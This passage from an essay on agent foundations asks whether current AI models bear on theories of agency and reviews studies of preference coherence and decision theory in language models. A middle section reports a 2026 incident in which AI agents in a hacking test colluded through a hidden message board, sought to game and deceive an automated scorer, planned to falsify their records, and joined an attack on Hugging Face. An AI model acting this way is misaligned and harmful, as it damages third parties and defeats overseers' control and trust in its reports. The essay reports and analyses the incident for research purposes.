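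One part of the question is definite enough for researchers to work on now, namely how the properties people call "coherence" are related. Coherence means having choices that fit a single set of preferences, but people use the word in several ways. They may mean that an agent's behaviour looks like the pursuit of one fixed goal, that it fits a consistent set of goals, or that the agent does not keep undermining itself. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* quotes an exchange that includes a proposal for a monograph listing all such properties and working out which are equivalent, which tend to occur together, and which are independent.

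The result would be evidence about what kind of concept agency is. If researchers proved that most of these properties were equivalent, as Church, Kleene and Turing did with definitions of computation, Altair's comparison would be much more plausible. If the properties occurred together in most people and AI models, but some kinds of training produced some of them without the others, agency would resemble metabolism, and researchers would have to measure how strongly the properties are connected. If the properties had little to do with one another, "agency" would be more like Fernand0's example of blueness, and researchers would do better to study each one under its own name.

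Altair could begin looking for equivalences with pencil and paper, without running an experiment. A proof might also show that one of the properties can, in principle, occur without another. To learn how often this happens in people or in AI models, someone would have to study them.

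## Whether existing systems are evidence about the agents the theory is meant for

Altair has an argument for leaving people and AI models alone while he works on the theory. He made it on LessWrong in August 2025, next to his examples from computing and physics, and it comes down to four claims:

1. Powerful agents do not exist, so nobody can experiment on them. Building one as a test would be foolish, because he expects such agents to be deadly by default.
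2. Experiments on existing AI models would not help him, because those models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand.
3. Agency is substrate-independent, meaning that it does not depend on what an agent is physically made of. Researchers can therefore work on it as they work on computation, without handling any particular system.
4. The field has enough data and lacks understanding. Chemists needed a great many measurements, because everyday experience fits too many different theories of matter. Altair thinks that decades of living among agents, and a lot of talking to other researchers, have told him what he needs to know about agency.

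He does not extend this to the rest of AI safety, where researchers can usefully experiment on existing models to interpret them or find out how they are dangerous. He checks his assumptions against reality as he goes and plans to apply the finished theory, but he expects most ideas to fail before they become theorems, so for now he has nothing to test. His case therefore depends on showing that looking at real systems would do little good in the years before he has a theory.

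### A theory that covers neither people nor current models

The anonymous commenter under Altair's post pointed out that scientists often look for things nobody has yet produced, such as a room-temperature superconductor. They do this by experimenting on materials that superconduct at low temperatures. The comparison is limited because a failed superconductor hurts nobody. The danger Altair describes is a reason not to build a very powerful agent as an experiment, but it doesn't justify ignoring the weaker systems that companies already run.

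The commenter then asked what a finished theory would imply about people and today's models, and why, if it implied nothing about either, anyone should expect it to be reliable about the AI systems of the near future. That expectation requires believing in a sharp line between the agents the theory applies to and everything else. If even people fall outside the theory, the first dangerous AI systems may too. The commenter quoted Soares, who expects the first minds that people build to be a "spaghetti-code mess" with no separate part that contains the goal. Soares co-wrote the field's first agenda, so this view comes from within the field.

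This objection is good only if the theory is about ideal agents, and Altair says his isn't. He wants testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which is in tension with his claim that current models don't show the phenomenon. He could reconcile the two. A theory of flight predicts that a stone will not glide and explains why, and a theory of agency might similarly predict that a certain model will abandon its goal when interrupted. But then experiments on that model would test the theory, even if the model is a poor agent.

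Some agent foundations researchers reject the second claim. One wrote that the field is about agents in the world today, including people, animals, markets, large organisations and language models. In this view, researchers study ideal agents mainly because nobody has the mathematics for realistic ones.

Substrate independence also supports Altair's position less than he suggests. If agency is the same thing in any material, experiments can use any material. One commenter on LessWrong wanted to survey many smooth cellular automata, which are simulated worlds where each point changes gradually according to the points around it, to see whether anything like an agent appears without being designed. The commenter had tried several times to explain why this should work, and had received only "confusing non-answers". Altair can fairly reply that a researcher without a definition of agency would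 not know what to look for in the simulations. But he says he is not sure which substrate-independent thing agency is, so he also needs some way to choose a definition.

The commenter's complaint about data was that nobody knows how far coherence arguments apply to real systems. These are arguments that an agent whose choices do not fit a single set of preferences will lose out by its own standards. Altair's replies did not address this. Part of the answer is mathematical, because it depends on what follows from the arguments' assumptions, but whether a given model meets those assumptions is a fact about the model.

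Altair's own description of the problem also implies a need for data. In ordinary science, he writes, people observe a phenomenon and look for its laws, whereas with AI they know the laws (the mathematics of computation, the learning algorithms) and want to know what will happen. His example is the fraction of AI systems that will undergo instrumental convergence, which means coming to seek things like resources and power because they are useful for almost any goal. Researchers can rarely calculate such a fraction from a learning algorithm. The obvious way to estimate it is to train some systems and count, though the count would directly cover only systems of that kind. Another commenter, Daniel C, thought that part of the field works the other way round, because researchers already expect powerful optimisation, know they want it to be safe, and are looking for algorithms, not yet invented,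 that could produce both.

### The claim that only deduction is possible

A writer who discussed Altair's post went further and argued that people can reason about superintelligence only by deduction. Once an AI system far more capable than people is out of their control, they cannot learn from the mistake and try again. They therefore cannot establish by trial and error that such a system is safe, so their reasoning has to be right the first time.

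The point about trial and error is correct, but deduction needs premises, and the writer accepts that these come from observing other things. The writer also accepts that experiments would be valuable if someone could show that some aspect of a superintelligence must behave like something people can study now. This is a demanding standard, because it requires a logical proof of the link. If the link between today's models and later ones is only probable, evidence about today's models is still evidence about later ones, though weaker.

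The same dispute arose in the comments on the 2026 post that compared agent foundations with continental philosophy. One commenter agreed that nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence that does not exist, but thought too many researchers conclude that current systems tell them almost nothing about it. Many kinds of superintelligent mind are possible, and the kind people get will probably depend on the path they take from present systems. Someone else replied that an AI might invent a new way of building AI, after which today's systems would no longer be a guide. Both could be right, because the first dangerous systems could closely resemble current ones even if their successors do not.

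The post's author suggested that, under a strict international treaty, developers could take small steps, stopping at one model and building the next only when everyone was sure of it. They would have to understand one more model at a time, which ought to be easier than understanding every possible mind. A critic answered that no test of behaviour can exclude deception, since a model might even encrypt its thoughts. This is a serious objection to trying to *prove* a model safe by watching it, but a much weaker one to watching for signs of danger, because a test can reveal danger even if it can't rule it out.

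### Ruthenis's argument about the wrong kind of system

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in the field, defended Altair's second claim at length, arguing that current AIs provide almost no data relevant to aligning general intelligence. Some people had looked at how language models work and concluded that the old fears of scheming AI were exaggerated. Ruthenis accepted their findings and rejected their conclusion:

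1. The old fears concern systems that understand the world and steer it towards their goals as people do, only better. People show that such systems are possible, and there is no reason to think that human intelligence is the limit.
2. Language models show no sign of hidden planning towards goals of their own.
3. Language models are therefore a different kind of system. Their harmlessness is a sign that they are not general intelligences, and does not show that a general intelligence would be harmless.
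4. AI companies want general intelligence and will change their designs until they have it. The current models are safe because they lack an ability, and the companies are trying to supply it.

He compared studying language models to studying the brains of gorillas to win debates about moral philosophy. He worried that a developer might correctly decide that today's models are safe, then make a small change to the design and fail to notice that the reasons no longer apply.

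On this argument, good behaviour by a language model is never reassuring, because it only shows that the model is the wrong kind of system. But evidence can still bear on the argument. If models from the same line of development began to plan, cooperate and deceive in pursuit of a goal, Ruthenis would have to count them as the right kind of system or say what they still lacked.

Commenters thought "almost no data" was too strong, and Ruthenis conceded that his title had overstated the case. One said a system as useful as a language model might have needed goals as strong as a chimpanzee's. People learned that it didn't, and that they can control language models far more easily than animals. Another asked why speculation about systems that had never existed deserved attention, and Ruthenis answered that he was generalising from people.

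A language model produces text a fragment at a time, with one pass through the network for each fragment. A third commenter suggested that even if a single pass is too weak for serious planning, a model could plan in ordinary language by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. This is the possibility that matters most now. Ruthenis expected it to need so much computing power that new designs would arrive first. His evidence included the repeated failures of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that had a language model set itself tasks in a loop. He added that he would not be completely astonished if some clever version worked.

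### How much to assume

Ruthenis and his critics disagree about how much of what is true of today's models will be true of later ones. Another critic of agent foundations, writing at about the same time, described a trade-off between assumptions about future AI. Assuming that it will be like the chatbots of 2023 allows endless experiments, but one new design could make the results worthless. Theorems that assume only that it will consist of agents would survive any change of design, but they may never be useful. The critic proposed the intermediate assumption that future AI will consist of neural networks trained by adjusting their internal numbers step by step to reduce their errors.

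An example shows what the extra assumption buys. Researchers in Max Tegmark's group at MIT proposed that a network learns in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the $k$-th piece removes an amount of error proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is some positive number. After the network has learned $n$ pieces, the error that remains to be removed is proportional to

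$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Researchers do find smooth curves like this when they train larger and larger networks. Some people, including Soares, fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly improve without its good behaviour keeping up. The critic used the curve to argue that if the cause were a small, simple core of intelligence that helps with nearly everything, a network would learn it early, so a sudden jump late in training would be unlikely.

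That conclusion cannot be derived just from the assumption that AI will be some kind of agent. But it fails if future systems are not neural networks, if networks do not learn in quanta (other researchers dispute that they do), or if the core is large. A commenter pointed out that a well-behaved network might write a successor of a quite different type, and that human values would have to survive that change as well. In contrast, the theorem in *Logical Induction* covers any computable reasoner that meets the criterion, however it works, but establishes nothing definite about what the reasoner does in any finite time.

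The chance that a project helps is roughly the chance that it gets a result multiplied by the chance that its assumptions hold for the systems that matter. To use invented numbers, a very general theory might have a 5% chance of a result and a 95% chance that its assumptions hold, which gives about 5%. Work on neural networks might have 30% and 60%, which gives 18%. Someone who expects a new kind of AI soon could lower the 60% to 10%, which gives 3%, and should then prefer the general theory. The case for the general theory thus depends on an estimate of how long current designs will last, which no one can work out from the definition of an agent.

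### The agents of July 2026

OpenAI lost control of a test eleven months after Altair claimed that existing models do not show the phenomenon. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. It was written by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

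On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone. Many had a task that could not be done as instructed, which the test's makers had not realised. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

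The agents' motive is the most interesting part for a theory of agency. Within hours they had found a shortcut to the answers. They did not think they could simply submit them, because they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. The real scoring did not reward this effort. Explaining it requires mentioning both the agents' goal and their false belief, which is how people normally explain what an agent does.

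The agents also divided the work. One agent arrived about ten hours after the main message board opened, decided to delegate, and sent out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it accounted for roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues followed 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

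The agents did all this for days without human direction. The coordinating agent handed out work from 9 July until at least 11 July, and the record of a single agent's reasoning and actions often ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). These figures measure how long the agents kept going, not how hard a task they could finish. The agents never found a general way past the scorer in the week that the investigators examined, but Wijk and colleagues credit the group with several intermediate steps that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have managed.

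More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. But the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

The second step of Ruthenis's argument does not hold for these models. They planned in written language, which he had thought too inefficient. Many of the agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but only to fool the automated scorer, and they showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, so this was not the silent plotting he feared. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI withheld some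 details of the research model's training, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new behaviour came from a change in design, as Ruthenis would have predicted, or from more training of a familiar design.

Altair's claim that harmless systems tell us little about dangerous ones still holds, but it now supports studying existing models, because some of them resemble the systems he was worried about. He could still reply that he wants to understand agents more powerful or more unified than these, but he would then need to say what these lack. His warning about danger looks sound, since OpenAI meant to keep the agents contained and did not. But companies are building such agents whether or not theorists approve, so a theorist does not prevent anything by declining to study them.

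### What the incident leaves open

The incident fits broad warnings about AI systems that deceive and seek power, but no theorem in agent foundations predicted a message board. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the incident exactly what people had predicted. He wrote that as a story it would have seemed overdone, with AIs that were "too idealized" and did strange decision-theoretic things nobody had trained them to do. Showell's complaint was about this kind of fit, which someone notices after the event.

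The agents' sacrifices show how little such a fit can establish. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one of them reasoned that it should "obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently let itself be persuaded. Functional decision theory offers an explanation, since an agent that chooses as if for every copy of its model could accept a loss whenever the copies together gain more than it loses.

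Slight concern for others would also explain the sacrifice. Let $p$ be an agent's chance of passing its own task, and let $B$ be the number of extra passes that others can expect from the experiment. The copy-minded agent accepts when $B > p$. An agent that gives others' passes only a small weight $w$ accepts when $wB > p$. The recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and told one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen its answer. For such an agent $p$ is close to zero, so it would accept under either rule. An agent that expected to pass and risked it anyway would help distinguish the two explanations.

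Training might account for the cooperation without either rule. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to one researcher, the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases. They did not investigate this because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. In July, before agreeing to that scope, METR had called for fuller inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. Without answers, nobody can tell whether these models have lasting goals they would pursue elsewhere, or a habit of beating scorers and helping whoever asks.

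The evidence has weaknesses. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and confined it to about a week of a two-month episode. The investigators had six days to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Wijk told the newspaper that the model's analysis was "very credulous". He and his colleagues warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about and may have made them seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Such errors would mislead someone looking for signs of agency. The message counts and the timing of the attack are more reliable than the accounts of why the agents acted.

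Even with perfect records, a theorist would have to decide whether the agent was each separate run, the model that most runs were copies of, or the whole group on the board. Jon Garcia, a commenter on Altair's LessWrong post, proposed in 2025 that agents are systems that keep their internal state within the range they need to survive, and that can represent any goal and adjust their behaviour to reach it. A run that knowingly risks crashing itself for the others seems to meet the second condition but not the first. The group comes closer to meeting both, because its projects continued as individual runs ended. So Garcia would have to drop the survival condition or say that the agent was the group. He would not have faced this choice with Altair's familiar examples, such as bottle caps and evolution.

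Researchers cannot settle these questions by running the same model again, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use it. Researchers will have to test a different model to learn whether an agent with a good chance of passing would give up that chance for the others.

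## Tests of theories about goals and choice

The agents that put their own scores at risk in July 2026 fit functional decision theory, but they fit a slight concern for others just as well. To get beyond that kind of fit, a researcher needs four things before looking at the data:

1. A formal claim, exact enough that supporters and critics agree about what follows from it.
2. An operationalisation, which is a rule saying which measurement on a real system stands for each term in the claim.
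3. A prediction that rival accounts do not share.
4. A statement of what a failed prediction would refute. It might be the theorem, the claim that the theorem describes this system, or only the choice of measurement.

Coherence is a good test case because it is based on an exact theorem and several groups have measured it in language models.

### The theorem and the money pump

In the 1940s John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The theorem concerns an agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

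- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- *Independence*: if it prefers L to M, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.

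Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $U$, giving each outcome a number, such that

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_i p_i\,U(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,U(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome $x_i$, and $L \succeq M$ means that the agent likes L at least as much as M. The numbers are fixed except for the zero point and the unit, as with temperature scales. Nothing in the theorem requires the agent to have these numbers stored anywhere.

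The usual argument for transitive preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A again, three cents poorer, so a thousand rounds would cost it $30.

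The money pump works only if there is a trader to make the offers and the agent judges each offer by itself. An agent that remembers the last round, or foresees the third trade, can refuse to trade and keep its cyclic preferences.

Suppose a researcher finds a language model that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The theorem would still hold, because the model fails one of the theorem's conditions. All the theorem implies about this model is that no utility function fits its choices. The finding would count against a different claim, that systems become coherent as they become more capable. People believe this partly because incoherent agents waste resources and training may remove the waste, but no proof settles it. If models kept getting better at hard tasks while their choices stayed as cyclic as before, the claim would be false for that kind of model.

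### Whether preferences grow more consistent

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested something close to this claim. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about pairs in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate a probability for each preference.

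Mazeika and colleagues then drew triples of outcomes at random and looked for cycles in the models' preferences. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three questions are cyclic, so a model answering at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The rate fell steeply as scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose, and was below 1% for the largest models. In larger models, a fitted utility function also predicted choices better, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

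The completeness axiom is exact, but the tests of it are looser than they look. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisive a model was. The axiom allows indifference, so an agent that was indifferent between all options would satisfy it perfectly and get the worst possible score. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the same name for a different measure, the probability that the model picks any option on the menu, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

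Rival accounts also predict that cycles become rarer as models grow. A small model that misreads questions will answer erratically, and erratic answers produce cycles, so larger models could show fewer cycles because they understand the questions better, even if nothing about their preferences had changed. The lottery result is harder to explain this way, particularly for gambles whose odds the model had to work out for itself. For example, the value it placed on a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the values it placed on individual candidates winning, weighted by the chances it gave them.

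Larger models look more coherent on the cycle measure, but less coherent over time on another measure in the same paper. Offered $1,000 now or a larger sum later, larger models discounted the future more *hyperbolically*, meaning that they cut the value of money steeply over the first months and more gently after that. For example, if a delay of $n$ months divides the value of money by $1+n$, then $1,500 next month is worth less than $1,000 today (750 against 1,000), but seen from a year earlier, the same $1,500 is worth more (about 107 against 77). An agent that discounts this way plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes its mind when the day comes, which a trader could exploit. Mazeika and colleagues did not check whether the models would reverse themselves, since one of the options was always money now.

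Critics mostly objected to the paper's use of forced choices. Its best-known finding was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked about the same countries on a four-point scale, which made the model favour one side, and on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, as in the original study, while the five-point scale gave much more uniform scores. So some of the "values" may come from forcing the model to choose when it would otherwise give a neutral answer. This weakens the claims about what models value more than the claim about cycles, though a ranking that appears only when the model is forced to choose is a poor guide to what a system will do.

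Other people noticed that some models' answers depended on which option came first. The researchers replied that a model that always picks "A" is expressing indifference, much as a person with no preference might take whatever is nearest. This is reasonable when the model has no preference between the two options, and averaging over both orders allows for it.

### Choices with consequences

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. A model might pick between two questions from the website Quora and then have to answer the one it picked, or pick between two pieces of office work and then have to start the one it picked. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of work tasks.

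More capable models again produced fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Nearly every model most preferred questions that let it write what it wrote when left to itself, and all of them avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues point out that training doesn't obviously explain some of these preferences, such as a dislike of real estate tasks.

Several models also had a strong bias towards options in one position on the page. Wang and colleagues removed this bias from their estimates of preference strength. It can also produce cycles, because a model that always picks the first of two randomly ordered options produces as many cycles as one that chooses at random. If any of the bias affected the count of cycles, part of the trend could be due to larger models having less position bias.

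Other work is less favourable to the claim. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then look for how bad it would have to consider each outcome for the decision to make sense. The probabilities matter because a strange choice can come from a strange belief rather than a strange preference. Wang and colleagues summarise their finding as only moderate coherence.

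Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, put related questions to separate copies of a model and check the answers against each other. If one copy gives a probability for A, another copy's probability for "A and B" should not be higher. They checked 567 such constraints by hand, covering both beliefs and preferences about subjects where evidence is scarce. The best models of August 2026 fell well short of full consistency.

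If these preferences are goals in a sense that matters for safety, a model ought to work harder for something it prefers. *Do LLMs have desires* describes a test of this. Telling models to give their absolute best effort did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so the experimenters chose tasks where effort makes a difference, namely persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect. A utility function that predicts a model's answers to a questionnaire but not its effort would be a goal only in a weak sense.

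These studies used utility theory as a measuring tool and did not alter it. Their results changed the evidence on how cycles vary with capability, which now favours fewer cycles in more capable models, at least for short questions.

### One noisy ranking, or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did propose a different model of the chooser. Earlier studies had assumed that a language model has one ranking and that its inconsistencies are noise. This assumption has a consequence that people can check. Write $p_{AB}$ for the probability that the model picks A over B. If $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, and the noise is of the same kind for every option, then

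$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

The gap between A and C includes both smaller gaps, so noise should hide it less often.

Researchers tested whether the preferences of seven open-weight models were transitive, using four tasks of 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the violations of transitivity were larger than a single noisy ranking could produce. They remained significant for every model and task when the wording and order of the questions were held fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

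This result need not contradict the under-1% figure, because a model can break the rule without any cycle. Suppose it picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60%, and A over C 70%. Its usual choices form a perfect ranking of A, B, C, so a count of cycles would find no problem, but the rule requires it to pick A over C at least 90% of the time. The models in the newer study were also fairly small, and the largest models had the lowest cycle rates.

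The result also doesn't quite refute the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model lets some outcomes be noisier than others. If the utility of C varies a lot, C will sometimes beat both A and B, and the rule can fail even though there is only one ranking. But no utility model of this type allows a true cycle in the probabilities, like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

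Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model has several rankings, each consistent, and uses one of them to answer each question. Its choices could then form cycles, as combined votes can even when each voter's preferences are consistent. On the car dilemmas, the fitted number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was about 2.6 for human respondents. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking.

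The explanation does not cover every case. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted number of rankings was 1, but the violations remained. For OLMo 3 7B, the number was nearly five on the populations of cities. Those questions have right answers, so plural values can't be the cause, though different half-remembered facts might be. The method also became less reliable at around five rankings in tests on artificial data.

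If the mixture account is right even some of the time, it raises a problem for theories of agency that start from one agent with one utility function. The theorem would apply to each ranking but not to the model as a whole. A theorist could treat the model as a group, which is the same choice that the agents on the message board posed. Chawla and colleagues say they are describing only the model's behaviour, not the mechanisms inside it.

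### Whether errors become more random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question. When a model gets something wrong, does it go wrong the same way each time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might, or differently each time? They asked the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

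Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. The second quantity is 0 if every mistake is the same and 1 if the mistakes have no pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. In every setting, errors became more random the longer the models reasoned or acted. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the last trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew,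 bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (random error), so they seemed to learn the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that their measure of incoherence has little to do with coherence in the sense used in AI safety. A powerful system with almost no bias and a small variance would count as extremely incoherent, while a broken one that always gives the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent. Another reader added that good poker players vary their play on purpose.

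In an example with invented numbers, a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 25%. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06. Its error is only 0.08 and its answers vary less than the small model's, but its error-incoherence is 75%.

Larger models can have more consistent preferences and also, on some tasks, make errors that are more random. Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's answers with its other answers, on questions that had no right answer. Hägele and colleagues compared answers with a known target and measured only how much of the error was random. Mazeika and colleagues also asked for one letter with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues found that randomness grew with the length of the work. A model could therefore rank 500 outcomes without a cycle and still fail a long programming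 task in a different way each time.

A *Hot Mess* coauthor accepted part of the criticism and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more exact name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the abstract on the ICLR conference website has only "incoherence". The coauthor still argued that the kind of error that remains after training is worth measuring, because companies train models to make fewer errors but put no real pressure on which kind remains.

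The finding about long reasoning also has a rival explanation. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, and found the long ones more random but about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may be able to reach only one or two of the possible answers plausibly, while a long one can reach more. The extra randomness would then come from the question and would not be evidence about the model.

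A commenter on RobertM's post said the measure could test a theory common in agent foundations. Many people in the field expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good goals do. A capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it can pursue that goal effectively. Random failures would be weak evidence against the theory. RobertM replied that a deceptive system could look friendly and erratic for as long as people were measuring it.

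Another participant in the discussion held that coherence goes with the ability to plan and adapt, regardless of how existing AI systems behave. It could emerge from larger models, a new kind of training, or some other design. This may be true, but people who hold the view in this form have not said what would refute it. Companies are trying to build systems that finish long projects, and such systems must be coherent in whatever sense that requires. It is still an open question whether they also need a single set of preferences. *Hot Mess* does not measure this, and so far the paper has changed only its vocabulary.

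### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is further from observation than coherence is, because it concerns what an agent *ought* to choose. Its best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the usual version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

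*Causal decision theory* looks only at what the choice brings about. The money is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. *Evidential decision theory* looks at what the choice indicates. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, then taking one box is better on average whenever

$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 \;>\; 1{,}000 + (1-p)\times 1{,}000{,}000,$$

that is, whenever $p$ is above 0.5005. Functional decision theory also favours one box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same decision procedure that the agent is running.

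Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* calls a problem Newcomblike if a choice is linked to the outcome by something other than the choice's physical effects. AI systems may face such problems often, since a developer can run many copies of one model and test in advance what it will do.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about such problems. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test skill and have right answers, for example about what a given theory recommends in a given case. Another 130 ask about attitudes and have no agreed answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces one of the attitude questions, in which two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

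The split matters because a student can explain a theory perfectly without believing it. Cooper and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the skill questions right, compared with 40% for guessing, which leaves little room to measure further improvement in skill.

### What models say they would choose

According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, the main finding of 2024 was that models with more skill and better scores on general tests were more likely to take one box. In 2026 members of the same team still found a correlation of about 0.8 between skill and rejecting causal decision theory across all the models they tested. The correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and only about 0.5 among OpenAI's.

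The correlation could arise because clever agents see that one-boxing is right, but other explanations fit it equally well. The models' training data may include a lot of text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, or the people who rated their answers may have liked the ones that sounded cooperative. Professional philosophers, who are presumably good at this kind of reasoning, lean towards two-boxing, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

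The LessWrong post tries to identify the theory behind the models' answers. It asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven chose one box. It then replaced the million dollars with $1,001, and only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 changed their answers. DeepSeek and Grok 4 both calculated that, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box is worth about $990 and two about $1,010, but Grok still chose one box.

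The author regards sticking with one box as the more principled response. But an agent following evidential or functional decision theory would also switch to two boxes at 99% accuracy, because both theories compare the same expected payoffs. It should stick with one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. The question didn't specify the predictor's accuracy, so the answers can't show whether a model was following a theory or repeating a familiar answer.

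All the models that answered a question about a gene that causes both smoking and cancer said they would smoke. Simple versions of evidential decision theory imply that one should not, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing and smoking, which are also the answers a LessWrong reader would expect to be approved. The author says that this was only an exploration, and that a rigorous test would put the questions to each model thousands of times.

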